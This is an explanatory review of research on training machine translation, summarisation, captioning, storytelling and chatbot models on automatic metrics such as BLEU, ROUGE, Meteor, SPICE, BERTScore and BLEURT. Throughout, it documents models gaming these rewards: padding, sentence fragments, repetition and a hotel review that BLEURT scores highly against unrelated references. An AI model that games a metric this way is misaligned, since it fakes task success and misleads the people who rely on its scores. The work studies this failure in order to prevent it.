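Callison-Burch and colleagues were cautious about the close result because judges declared ties in 47% of comparisons between systems, compared with the usual 21% for European languages. Urdu was hard to translate, and people may be bad at choosing between two poor translations.

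TESLA clearly won a second experiment. In *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011) tuned the same kind of software on BLEU, TER, TESLA-F and the simpler TESLA-M, for translation into English from French, Spanish and German, with one reference per sentence. Four judges for each language pair saw the source and the reference and ranked the four outputs for 200 sentences. The table shows how often they preferred the output tuned on TESLA-M and how often they preferred the output tuned on BLEU. Kappa measures the agreement between judges.

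| Source language | Preferred TESLA-M tuning | Preferred BLEU tuning | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 52.1% | 29.1% | 0.53 |
| Spanish | 50.6% | 31.0% | 0.42 |
| German | 36.9% | 28.1% | 0.10 |

All three differences are statistically significant, although the judges of the German translations agreed barely more often than they would by chance. TESLA-F did about as well against BLEU. TESLA's developers also ran this experiment, but the judges saw the outputs in random order.

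The BLEU-tuned systems scored higher on BLEU than the TESLA-M-tuned systems in every language pair. On French, they scored 0.524, compared with 0.501. People preferred the translations from the TESLA-M-tuned systems, which a developer looking only at BLEU would have rejected.

It isn't clear why TESLA-F did well here and badly on Urdu. Dahlmeier and colleagues, who entered it in the WMT competition, thought the Urdu references were worse than WMT's usual news translations. They also suspected the weights in TESLA-F, which came from rankings of other translations made in 2008. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested either.

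### Separating leniency from length

TESLA-M differs from BLEU in both which words it matches and how it weights the score. It accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, and it gives partial credit to unrelated words with the same part of speech. It also gives recall a weight of 0.8 and multiplies an n-gram's weight by 0.1 for each function word in it.

The most visible effect of tuning on TESLA was longer output. Averaged over the three language pairs, translations had 26.6 words per sentence with TESLA-M tuning and 22.4 with BLEU tuning, compared with 22 in the human translations. BLEU tuning came closer to the human length, but when Liu and colleagues read the translations, those tuned on BLEU often seemed too short and those tuned on TESLA did not seem too long. BLEU tuning tended to pick shorter phrases and drop small words. For example, TESLA-M tuning produced *at the expense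 of a greater debt*, while BLEU tuning left out *at* and *greater*.

In another sentence, the BLEU-tuned system wrote *without money*, while the TESLA-M-tuned system wrote *without this money*. A machine translation system may need more words than a skilled translator to express the same content. If so, a system that matches the average length of human translations has left something out.

Systems tuned on TESLA choose better function words, which is surprising at first because TESLA hardly counts them. Liu and colleagues suggest that this gives the language model more freedom. Under BLEU, a function word that isn't in the reference can break several matching n-grams, so tuning favours wording that avoids that risk. With TESLA, tuning can leave the choice to the language model, which scores fluent wording higher.

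To get the same benefit from BLEU, Liu and colleagues proposed a stronger brevity penalty, more emphasis on recall and a lower weight for function words. They expected that, in the ideal case, a BLEU with these changes would give results similar to TESLA-M's, but they didn't test the proposal. It didn't include synonyms, which have little to do with length or function words.

Chen, Kuhn and Larkin (2012) tested PORT, a metric designed for tuning that combines precision, recall and word order. It needs no outside resources, so it has no synonym or paraphrase list. The experiments covered five conditions and four language pairs. They report that tuning on PORT beat tuning on BLEU on four automatic metrics, including BLEU itself, and in a human comparison on 300 source sentences. A metric can therefore be a better tuning target than BLEU without accepting synonyms.

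Comparing TESLA-F with TESLA-M partly tests the effect of extra leniency, because TESLA-F also matches phrases that share a translation in another language. On Spanish, judges preferred the system tuned on TESLA-F 33.4% of the time and the one tuned on TESLA-M 25.9% of the time. The differences on French and German were not significant, and on German the judges preferred TESLA-M more often. Even the gain on Spanish may come from TESLA-F's language model or learned weights rather than its more lenient matching.

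Leniency probably contributed to the length of TESLA's output. TESLA-M gives partial credit even to unrelated nouns, so adding any noun to the candidate earns half a match among the single words if the reference still has an unmatched noun. By the threshold for padding, with a recall weight of 0.8 and an F of 0.4, an extra word needs an expected credit of only 0.08 to raise the score. The recall weight therefore lets a system gain from false matches without knowing anything about the reference. The incentive is strong for single words, but pairs and triples limit it because each word in a longer n-gram needs a suitable counterpart.

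On the European languages, the extra length this encouraged was mostly welcome. On Urdu, Dahlmeier and colleagues checked 200 sentences and found that TESLA-F tuning gave 22.5 words per sentence, against 18.7 for BLEU tuning and 19.8 for the references. People still preferred the BLEU-tuned output, even though it was shorter than the references. Longer output can therefore be either gaming or an improvement, depending on whether the added words add meaning that the translation lacked.

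The small number of weights may explain why these experiments found little direct effect from synonyms. Cer and colleagues found that allowing block moves at a low penalty in TER made almost no difference compared with WER, and concluded that tuning on a newer metric helps only if the system's models can make use of what the metric rewards. The same reasoning applies to synonyms. A metric may accept *little* for *small*, but the system can choose between them only through weights that also affect every other word. A system with millions of adjustable weights would have more ways to exploit the synonym list.

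### Changing the references instead of the matching

A developer can also make a metric accept more wordings by keeping the matching strict and changing the references, most simply by collecting several for each sentence. WMT's two BLEU-tuned systems differ only in the number of references used for tuning. Judges preferred the four-reference system in 20% of comparisons and the single-reference system in 15%, and the rest were ties. On Urdu, at least, three additional human translations per sentence brought little visible benefit.

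*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger effect from rewording the references. Human translators often follow the source sentence closely, so standard references tend to use literal wording and keep the source's word order. Systems that translate the same way then score higher on BLEU. Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to rewrite 1,500 German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then developed an English-German neural system twice, once using BLEU with standard references and once using BLEU with the rewritten ones. The test sentences were new to both systems.

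| | Developed on standard references | Developed on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human rating of quality (6 = perfect) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

Professional linguists rated 1,000 sentences for quality, and others compared 1,000 pairs for fluency. The system that scored more than five BLEU points lower was clearly better by both measures.

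The system developed on standard references translated *Tomorrow's a different beast* word by word as *Morgen ist ein anderes Biest*, which makes little sense in German. The other system wrote *Morgen ist alles anders* ("tomorrow everything is different"). For *You have to tip your cap*, the standard system again translated word by word, while the other used the German idiom for raising one's hat. The freer style sometimes failed too, as when it translated *run* in *such a run* as *Ansturm* instead of the literal *Lauf*, which was correct.

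A synonym list adds credit for alternative words and keeps the credit for the usual one, whereas Freitag and colleagues replaced the usual wording in the references, so a system could no longer earn much from it. The score of 13.7 shows how few n-grams still match, and those that do tend to be content that is hard to rephrase. The n-grams that gave the standard system its lead on ordinary BLEU included *Er sagte, dass* ("he said that"), while the other system's lead on paraphrased references came from sequences such as *Menschen ums Leben kamen* ("people lost their lives"). Stock phrases were among the easiest ways to gain precision under exact matching, and paraphrasing the reference removes much of that gain. It also adds no false synonyms, because a word still has to match exactly.

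Tuning the weights accounts for only part of the difference between the two systems. For both, Freitag and colleagues used MERT to weight 23 model scores, then used the weighted scores to choose one translation from the 50 best candidates. But they also chose each system's components using its own version of BLEU. Averaging the predictions of four models, a common technique, raised standard BLEU on the test set from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered the paraphrased score from 13.6 to 13.3, so only the standard system used it. Choosing among candidates then raised the standard system's standard BLEU from 43.6 to 45.0 and lowered the other system's from 41.1 to 39.8. Of the final 5.2-point gap, 2.5 points come from the averaging and 2.7 from the choice of candidates. The human ratings cover only the finished systems, so they don't show how much each step contributed to quality. The development sets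 also differed, since the standard one included sentences originally written in German.

Freitag and colleagues considered whether paraphrased references might contain "metric honeypots", settings that produce bad translations with high scores, but their final system did not end up with such settings. It also kept its advantage, by 13.5 to 13.1, on paraphrases of a second translator's references, so it hadn't just adapted to one person's wording. The experiment covers a single language pair, and MERT could only choose among translations to which a well-trained neural model already gave a high probability. That left few opportunities to find a honeypot, even if the references contain some.

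## Neural text generators trained on overlap metrics

MERT sets a few dozen weights at most, and in the German experiment it could only choose among translations to which the model already gave high probability. Policy-gradient training has neither limit. It adjusts every weight of a neural network to raise a metric's score, so the network can learn to produce a particular word in a particular context and may produce text unlike any of its earlier output.

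### Training a network on a score

A neural generator writes one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, based on the input and the words so far. In ordinary (maximum-likelihood) training, developers show it human texts and adjust the weights to make each next word more probable. This training doesn't use the overlap metric, and the metric can't simply replace the likelihood. The usual method adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the result, but an overlap count stays the same until the generator chooses a different word.

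A policy-gradient method gets around this by trial and error. The network writes a text by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. The metric scores the text, and the training program compares the score with a baseline. If the score is higher than the baseline, the program makes every word of the text more probable in its context. If it is lower, the program makes them less probable. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the update as

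$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\,\big(r(w) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)$$

Here w is the sampled text, r(w) is its score, b is the baseline, and p is the probability that the network with weights θ generates w. Training reduces the loss L. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, which makes the terms containing b cancel out on average. But a well-chosen baseline makes individual updates less noisy.

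In self-critical training, the baseline is the score of the network's own normal output:

$$b = r(\hat{w})$$

where ŵ is the text the network writes when it takes the most probable word at every step. Suppose the metric is BLEU, the reference is again *a man is fishing from a small boat*, and the network normally writes *a man is fishing in a boat*, which scores 0.39. Three possible samples would have these effects:

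| Sampled caption | BLEU | Its probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| *a man is fishing from a boat* | 0.73 | higher |
| *a man is fishing without a boat* | 0.39 | unchanged |
| *his a man is fishing from small boat* | 0.59 | higher |

The update favours the nonsensical third caption over the network's normal output and does nothing to discourage the false second one.

After each update, the network draws new texts from the changed probabilities. A wording that gained probability turns up more often, and so do variations on it, some of which score higher still. Training can therefore search far more texts than tuning can. Rennie and colleagues' captioner had a vocabulary of 10,096 words, which allows about 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences. A network with random weights would almost never produce one that scores well, so developers start from a network trained on likelihood. The search then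 begins among sensible texts, but the formula does not prevent it from leaving them.

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, described the method as popular and proposed a different baseline. The method was still in use for captions in 2024, when *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* described a captioner trained on CIDEr, with the average score of several samples as the baseline.

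### Summaries trained on ROUGE

The clearest evidence from human ratings that training on overlap metrics leads to gaming comes from news summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a summariser on likelihood. They then continued training it in two ways, once with ROUGE-L as the only target and once with a mixture of ROUGE-L and likelihood. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, with five ratings for each summary.

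| Trained on | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst summaries. The most common fault was a series of broken sentences towards the end. A summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts sensibly but later reads "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, while the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article has 41.58.

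Fragments probably raise the score for the same reason padding does. With precision and recall weighted equally, as in F1, an extra word raises the expected score if its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 39, a word therefore needs only about a 20% chance of extending the match. A stray *in* or *the* could well have that chance, while the words needed to finish the sentence might not. When Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-2 instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. They reported their scores with stemming on, but these faults don't depend on stemming, since exact matching gives the same credit to a stray *in*.

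The mixed objective adds the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\,L_{\text{ROUGE}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984. Because γ also has to correct for a large difference in size between the two losses, the likelihood term's small weight doesn't mean it has little influence. That term penalises the network whenever it makes the human summary less probable, so the network can't move all its probability to fragments. The mixture scored 2.2 points lower on ROUGE-L than training on ROUGE alone, but almost three points higher on readability. It also beat likelihood training on all the metrics and both human ratings, so ROUGE was useful as part of the target.

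Other papers took the same precaution. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used a mixed loss in all its experiments to keep the summaries readable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) warned that ROUGE alone could cause repetition and less fluent text.

### Captioners trained on each metric

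Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioner separately on four metrics, of which only Meteor is lenient. Each time, they started from the likelihood-trained version, trained it further on one metric (CIDEr-D for CIDEr) and scored the result on all four. The table gives the starting scores and how much each kind of further training changed them.

| | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
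| Score after likelihood training | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Change after training on CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Change after training on BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Change after training on ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| Change after training on Meteor | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most for the captioner trained on it. Training on any of the strict metrics also raised the other three scores. Training on Meteor lowered the other three and raised Meteor by only 0.4 points more than training on CIDEr did. This fits the idea that lenient matching is easier to exploit but doesn't establish it, because Meteor also differs from the others in how it treats recall and word order, and Rennie and colleagues didn't have people rate the captions.

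Strict matching didn't prevent gaming here either. In their supplement, Rennie and colleagues describe an early problem with CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr designed to resist gaming. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains in score, despite the length penalty and the clipping. The problem disappeared when they counted the marker that ends each caption as a word. Human captions almost never end in *a*, so CIDEr-D gives the pair formed by *a* and the end marker a high rarity weight. Because that pair matches nothing, it lowers the score of any caption that ends in *a*.

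Training on CIDEr also made the captioner favour a single wording. Rennie and colleagues printed the average log probability per word for their sample captions. For a photograph of a bird, the likelihood-trained and CIDEr-trained systems both ranked *a white bird flying over a body of water* first. Its average was −0.455 under likelihood training and −0.025 under CIDEr training, or 63% and 98% per word. The probability of the whole nine-word caption therefore rose from about 2% to about 80%. Exact matching should have this effect because it favours the usual wording. But any reward would concentrate probability on its best-scoring outputs to some extent, and this is only one picture.

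### A storyteller trained on Meteor

The Meteor-trained captioner lost points but presumably still described photographs, whereas a story generator trained on Meteor ended up writing nonsense. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied visual storytelling, in which a system writes a short story about five photographs from an album. They started with a likelihood-trained network and trained it further on one metric at a time, using five human stories per album as references.

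| Trained on | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Meteor | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| Meteor | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

One story from the Meteor-trained network begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and ends with "it were to be the". Wang and colleagues give it as an example of text with an average Meteor score of 40.2. Nobody rated these stories, but they are clearly worse than ordinary output, so the network gained 5.4 points by gaming the metric.

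Several parts of Meteor could have produced the gain, but lenient matching is the least likely explanation. BLEU-1, which counts only identical single words, rose by 5.8 points. The network had therefore found more exact matches, either because a larger share of its words matched or because longer stories avoided the brevity penalty. Of the 38 words in the printed story, 35 are words like *the*, *to* and *were*, and only *great*, *time* and *lot* carry much meaning. The network could match most of these exactly without a synonym list.

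Common words seem to have been the main source of credit. CIDEr, which gives them little weight, fell from 8.7 to 1.2. Meteor can also give function words less weight than content words, but their weight was evidently still high enough that using them raised the score.

Meteor's order penalty was too weak to keep the score from rising, even though BLEU-4 fell by half and long matching runs had therefore become much rarer. The penalty is capped, so in the Tuning setting a text keeps half of its score for precision and recall even if no two matched words are next to each other.

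A high weight on recall may also have helped, since it rewards adding words that might not match, and *the* is more likely to match than almost any other word. But heavy padding would have lowered BLEU-1, so the stories probably weren't much too long.

ROUGE-L accepts no synonyms or paraphrases and, unlike Meteor, doesn't penalize gaps between matching words. Training on it produced equally meaningless text, which repeats "we the was a . and to the". Gaming on this scale therefore doesn't require lenient matching, though the synonym and paraphrase matchers may still have added to Meteor's gain. Testing this would require training the same network on Meteor with those matchers switched off, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

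The effect of training on overlap also depends on the task. If five people caption a photograph of a boat, most will mention the boat, so a captioning system scores better by recognising it. But when five people write stories about the same album, the stories may share little beyond *we*, *had* and *the*. Those words are then the safest choice for a system trained on overlap, just as stock questions are in conversation.

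With BLEU and CIDEr, by contrast, many sensible stories scored close to zero, so the network got little guidance and its scores hardly moved. Workers saw a human story and a machine story for the same photographs and had to pick the human one. They wrongly picked the machine's 22.4% of the time after likelihood training, 23.4% after BLEU training and only 13.8% after CIDEr training. CIDEr training thus seems to have made the stories worse without raising the CIDEr score, so this is a failure of training rather than gaming.

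Wang and colleagues responded by learning a reward from human stories. According to *BERT-hLSTMs* (2020), much of the later research on reward-based training for visual storytelling also looked for better rewards.

### Comparing meanings with SPICE

If matching common words is the problem, a metric could ignore wording and compare only what two captions assert. SPICE does this. A program first analyses the grammar of each caption and turns it into a list of propositions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Anderson and colleagues list six for *a young girl standing on top of a tennis court*: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of the court. If T(c) is the set of propositions in the candidate and T(S) the set in all the references together, then

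$$P = \frac{|T(c)\otimes T(S)|}{|T(c)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T(c)\otimes T(S)|}{|T(S)|}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where ⊗ selects the propositions that match. Two words match if they have the same dictionary form or share a WordNet synonym set. A relation earns credit only if all three of its parts match.

The candidate *a girl standing on a court* contains four propositions. With the caption above as the only reference, three of them match if *on* doesn't count as *on top of*, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and SPICE is 0.6. Appending *and a girl standing on a court* leaves the score at 0.6, because the propositions form a set and repeating one doesn't add to it. The overlap metrics would normally penalise the extra words.

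Anderson and colleagues warned that someone could game SPICE with captions that contain only objects, attributes and relations and ignore grammar, because the metric does not measure fluency and relies on captions being well formed. They suggested adding a measure of fluency where this does not hold, but left it out by default to keep the metric simple.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a captioner on SPICE and got long, repetitive and often ungrammatical sentences. Part of the caption for a picture of a fire engine reads "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". All four examples they print reach the 30-word maximum, and most stop mid-phrase.

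SPICE does not penalize repetition and penalizes wrong guesses only slightly. The score is an F1, so adding a proposition raises the expected score whenever the proposition's chance of matching exceeds half the current score. The captioner can keep adding relations between things it has already named, and some of these relations will match. The synonym list seems to have played little part, since none of the four captions depends on an odd synonym.

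The list also made only a small difference in validation. On the COCO challenge entries, restricting SPICE to exact matches lowered its correlation with overall quality from 0.88 to 0.84 and raised its correlation with correctness from 0.89 to 0.90.

Despite these high correlations, SPICE made a very poor training target. Liu and colleagues argue that a good metric should give high scores to the captions people consider good and to no others, and that SPICE meets only the first requirement. The COCO challenge entries were mostly fluent, so a correlation on them couldn't reveal this failure.

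To fix this, they added SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights and called the sum SPIDEr. SPICE rewards correct content, and CIDEr rewards matching runs of up to four words, which repetitive text mostly lacks. The captioner trained on SPIDEr wrote *a red fire truck is on a city street* for the fire engine image.

Liu and colleagues also had people rate captions of 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent, with three raters per caption. They compared captioners trained on SPIDEr, on likelihood and on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, Meteor and ROUGE. Raters found 38% of the likelihood-trained captions better than "bad", compared with 87% of captions written by people in an earlier check. Both metric-trained captioners did significantly better than the likelihood-trained one. The SPIDEr-trained captioner beat the one trained on the weighted sum by about four percentage points (p = 0.014), although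 the latter scored higher on all the standard metrics. They left the SPICE-only captioner out of the rating study because its output was so poor.

Combining metrics can make a reward slow to compute. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reports that CIDEr and SPIDEr gave the best overall results as rewards, but most of its experiments used CIDEr alone because SPICE, which is part of SPIDEr, took too long to compute.

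### BLEU as a reward for language models

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU as the reward for a chatbot and got good answers, although the results above suggest it would be a bad reward because chatbot answers can vary even more than stories. They first checked whether BLEU agrees with people's choices between two answers to the same request, using 889 requests from a public chatbot comparison site. With answers from five strong language models as references, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer was right 65.1% of the time, and two neural networks trained on human preferences (reward models) were right about 76% to 78% of the time.

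Three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights were trained on the 5,000 requests, out of 50,000, on which the models' first answers scored lowest. Each model wrote eight answers to each request. The training program scored the answers by BLEU against a reference and raised the probability of those that scored above the average for that request. The table gives average scores on four tests of how well a model follows instructions.

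| Model | Before | Imitating the references | Trained on a reward model | Trained on BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU did better than imitation on both Qwen models and came close to reward-model training on the larger one. The improvement depended on BLEU, not just on the extra training, because training on random scores left the larger model almost unchanged (35.3) and made the smaller one worse (25.8). Training on BLEU also didn't seem to make the answers less creative. On a set of creative tasks, the larger model scored 66.7 after BLEU training, 67.2 after reward-model training and 60.4 after imitation.

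Another language model graded all these tests, so the results wouldn't reveal gaming that also raised that model's grades. Chang and colleagues therefore had two people compare 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained on a reward model. The two judges rated the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of pairs. The second figure includes ties, so it is less favourable than it looks. Both judges were co-authors of the paper, though they hadn't seen the outputs before and didn't know which model wrote which answer. This rules out a collapse like the storyteller's, but it can't show that the two models are equally good.

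### Why a model may stay close to sensible text

Chang and colleagues attribute their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. They didn't test these explanations separately, but a simple argument supports the first: training can only reward text that the model writes. Eight answers to each of 5,000 requests make 40,000 samples. If a strong model would produce a certain kind of nonsense once in a million answers, that nonsense will probably never appear among them. A weak model already writes broken sentences now and then, so training can reward them if they score well and make them more common.

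Developers can also limit drift directly by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The training objective is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(w)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0\big)$$

where p₀ gives the starting model's probabilities, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that maximise this objective are

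$$p^*(w) \propto p_0(w)\, e^{\,r(w)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is a million times less likely to write a nonsensical answer than a good one, but the nonsense scores 0.2 higher on the metric. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, training multiplies the relative probability of the nonsense by e², or about 7, so the good answer is still over 100,000 times more likely. With β at 0.01, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the nonsense becomes almost 500 times more likely than the good answer. If a stronger starting model made the nonsense a trillion times less likely, the good answer would still be about 2,000 times more likely after training with β at 0.01.

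The best evidence that limiting drift works is still the summarisation experiment by Paulus and colleagues. Their likelihood term keeps the network close to human summaries instead of its starting point, but it restrains the network in a similar way. Both runs used the same starting network and reward, and adding the likelihood term raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04.

The evidence for strong starting models is much weaker. The BLEU-trained chatbots and the Meteor-trained storyteller differ in task, metric, references and training method, as well as in the quality of the starting model. The chatbots were also trained for only about 1,250 batches of four requests each, and longer training might have led to exploits that did not appear in this run.

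After training with BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 51.6%, although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Chang and colleagues don't consider this gaming, since the word earns almost no credit, and think that training amplified a slight existing tendency. The same process could amplify a tendency that does raise the score.

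## Learned metrics as training targets

The reward models that Chang and colleagues compared with BLEU are learned metrics. A learned metric uses a neural network to score text, so nobody has to list which words count as the same. This removes several weaknesses of synonym lists, but it also makes the score hard to predict for text unlike anything the network has processed before, and training a system on the score can produce such text.

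### From a synonym list to a learned similarity

Meteor treats two words as synonyms only if its list pairs them, whereas BERTScore, a metric from 2019, measures how similar they are. It turns each word into a vector using BERT, a network that learned to predict missing words in a large collection of text. The vector depends on the surrounding sentence, so *close* gets different vectors in *close the door* and *the shop is close to the station*.

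BERTScore then pairs each word with its most similar counterpart in the other text, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the reference has word vectors r₁ to rₘ and the candidate has c₁ to cₙ, all scaled to length 1, then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\; r_i\cdot c_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\; r_i\cdot c_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is *small boat*, and the cosine is 0.9 between *little* and *small*, 0.6 between *wooden* and *small*, and 1 between the two occurrences of *boat*. Then *little boat* scores 0.95 and *wooden boat* 0.80. The metric recognizes *little* without a synonym list, but it also gives most of the credit to *wooden*, which fits the same place in the sentence but means something different.

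Because its vectors depend on context, BERTScore should make fewer wrong-sense matches than Meteor, such as *sound* with *voice*. Scrambling a sentence should also change its vectors and lower its score. But BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so several candidate words can match the same reference word. Adding a word can't lower recall if the other vectors stay about the same, and it raises precision whenever the word's best cosine is above the current average. If precision were 0.85, a second *boat* would raise the score because its best cosine would be higher than that.

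In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) scored one set of unreadable summaries with ROUGE, Meteor and BERTScore. All three metrics gave them scores close to or above those of summaries from strong summarisers. Neither Meteor's matching of listed synonyms nor BERTScore's learned similarity prevented the high scores that the summaries got under ROUGE's stricter matching.

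### Predicting a human rating

Unlike BERT's vectors, BLEURT and COMET are trained on human judgments of quality, and they predict a person's rating from the whole text. According to *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), BLEURT's developers first trained BERT on artificial sentence pairs to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, then trained it further on human ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019. BLEURT compares the candidate with the reference. COMET also takes the source text as input, and a later version, COMETKiwi, uses the source and candidate without a reference.

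In principle, a learned metric can close loopholes that no counting rule can. *A man is fishing without a boat* gets the same BLEU score as *a man is fishing in a boat*, but human raters would mark the first sentence down, and a network trained on their ratings can learn to do the same. COMET can also recognise a correct translation that differs from the reference, because it compares the translation with the source too.

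A learned metric's errors don't follow a rule that anyone can read. Shu and colleagues constructed an example in which the reference is about a coach of *Zach LaVine*. Two candidates differ only in the name, which is *Zach Curry* in one and *Zach Bryant* in the other. Both names are wrong, yet BLEURT gives the first 0.164 and the second 0.008.

A learned metric can make larger errors on text further from its training data. A word-counting formula has to give zero to a candidate that shares no words with the reference, but a network doesn't. Its developers adjust millions of weights until its predictions fit the rated examples, and many different settings would fit those examples about equally well but give different scores to other text. The rated examples come from real translation systems, so nearly every candidate is at least an attempt to translate the right sentence. They therefore provide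 little information about how to score a fluent paragraph on another subject.

### Minimum risk training on six metrics

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for such errors by training translation systems on the metrics. They tested BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, UniTE and BARTScore. UniTE, like COMET, predicts human ratings, and they used it both with and without the source text. BARTScore uses a language model to measure how probable one text is given another. The systems translated English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish.

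Each system first went through ordinary likelihood training. Yan and colleagues then switched to minimum risk training, which lowers the expected loss

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat{y}\in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\;\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

Here x is a source sentence, y its reference translation, ŷ a candidate translation, and Δ a loss that is low when the metric's score is high. Summing over all possible translations is infeasible, so training used 12 candidates for each sentence, found by a search for the most probable ones.

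If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the risk is their probability-weighted average loss, 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.25. Training makes the first candidate less probable, because its loss is above 0.25, and the other two more probable. The risk works like the baseline in policy-gradient training. The main difference is that the candidates here are the system's most likely outputs instead of random samples, so a strange sentence has to become fairly probable before a high metric score can reinforce it.

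The table shows the percentage change in four of the English-to-German scores between the end of likelihood training and the point where the metric used as the training target peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
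| UniTE, without source | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107.5% | +15.0% | −435.0% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −176.8% | −79.8% | −574.4% |

Training on BLEURT destroyed the translations from English into German and Chinese. It cut BLEU by half from English into Finnish but lowered COMET by only 8%. In the three directions into English, it lowered BLEU by between 1% and 7% and raised COMET. Training on BARTScore was worse, and the translations collapsed in every direction except Finnish to English.

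COMET and UniTE caused no collapse anywhere. Training on COMET lowered BLEU in all six directions, by 3% to 15%. Yan and colleagues think the systems may only have chosen different words with the right meaning. That is plausible, but a small loss of quality could also have lowered BLEU. BERTScore moved least and usually peaked within 300 training steps.

### A hotel review that fits every reference

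After training on BLEURT, the English-German system translated many unrelated sentences as the same hotel review. The review praises the location and the staff, and contains the non-word *hilfehilfsbereit* (roughly "help-helpful"). Two versions of it, which differ by one capital letter, make up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

BLEURT gives the review 0.87 when the reference is *123*, 0.90 when it is *a* and 0.83 when it is *May the sunshine always be with you*. These scores are high, since most lie between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues call a sentence that scores well against unrelated references a universal translation. BARTScore's universal translations are cruder. On German to English, the most frequent output was *Mallorca!* repeated over and over.

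They trace the hotel review to the translation system's training data, which contains many similar reviews. The system could therefore already produce such a sentence easily, and it could get into the 12 candidates. They suggest that BLEURT scores it highly because BLEURT's training data also comes from translation collections.

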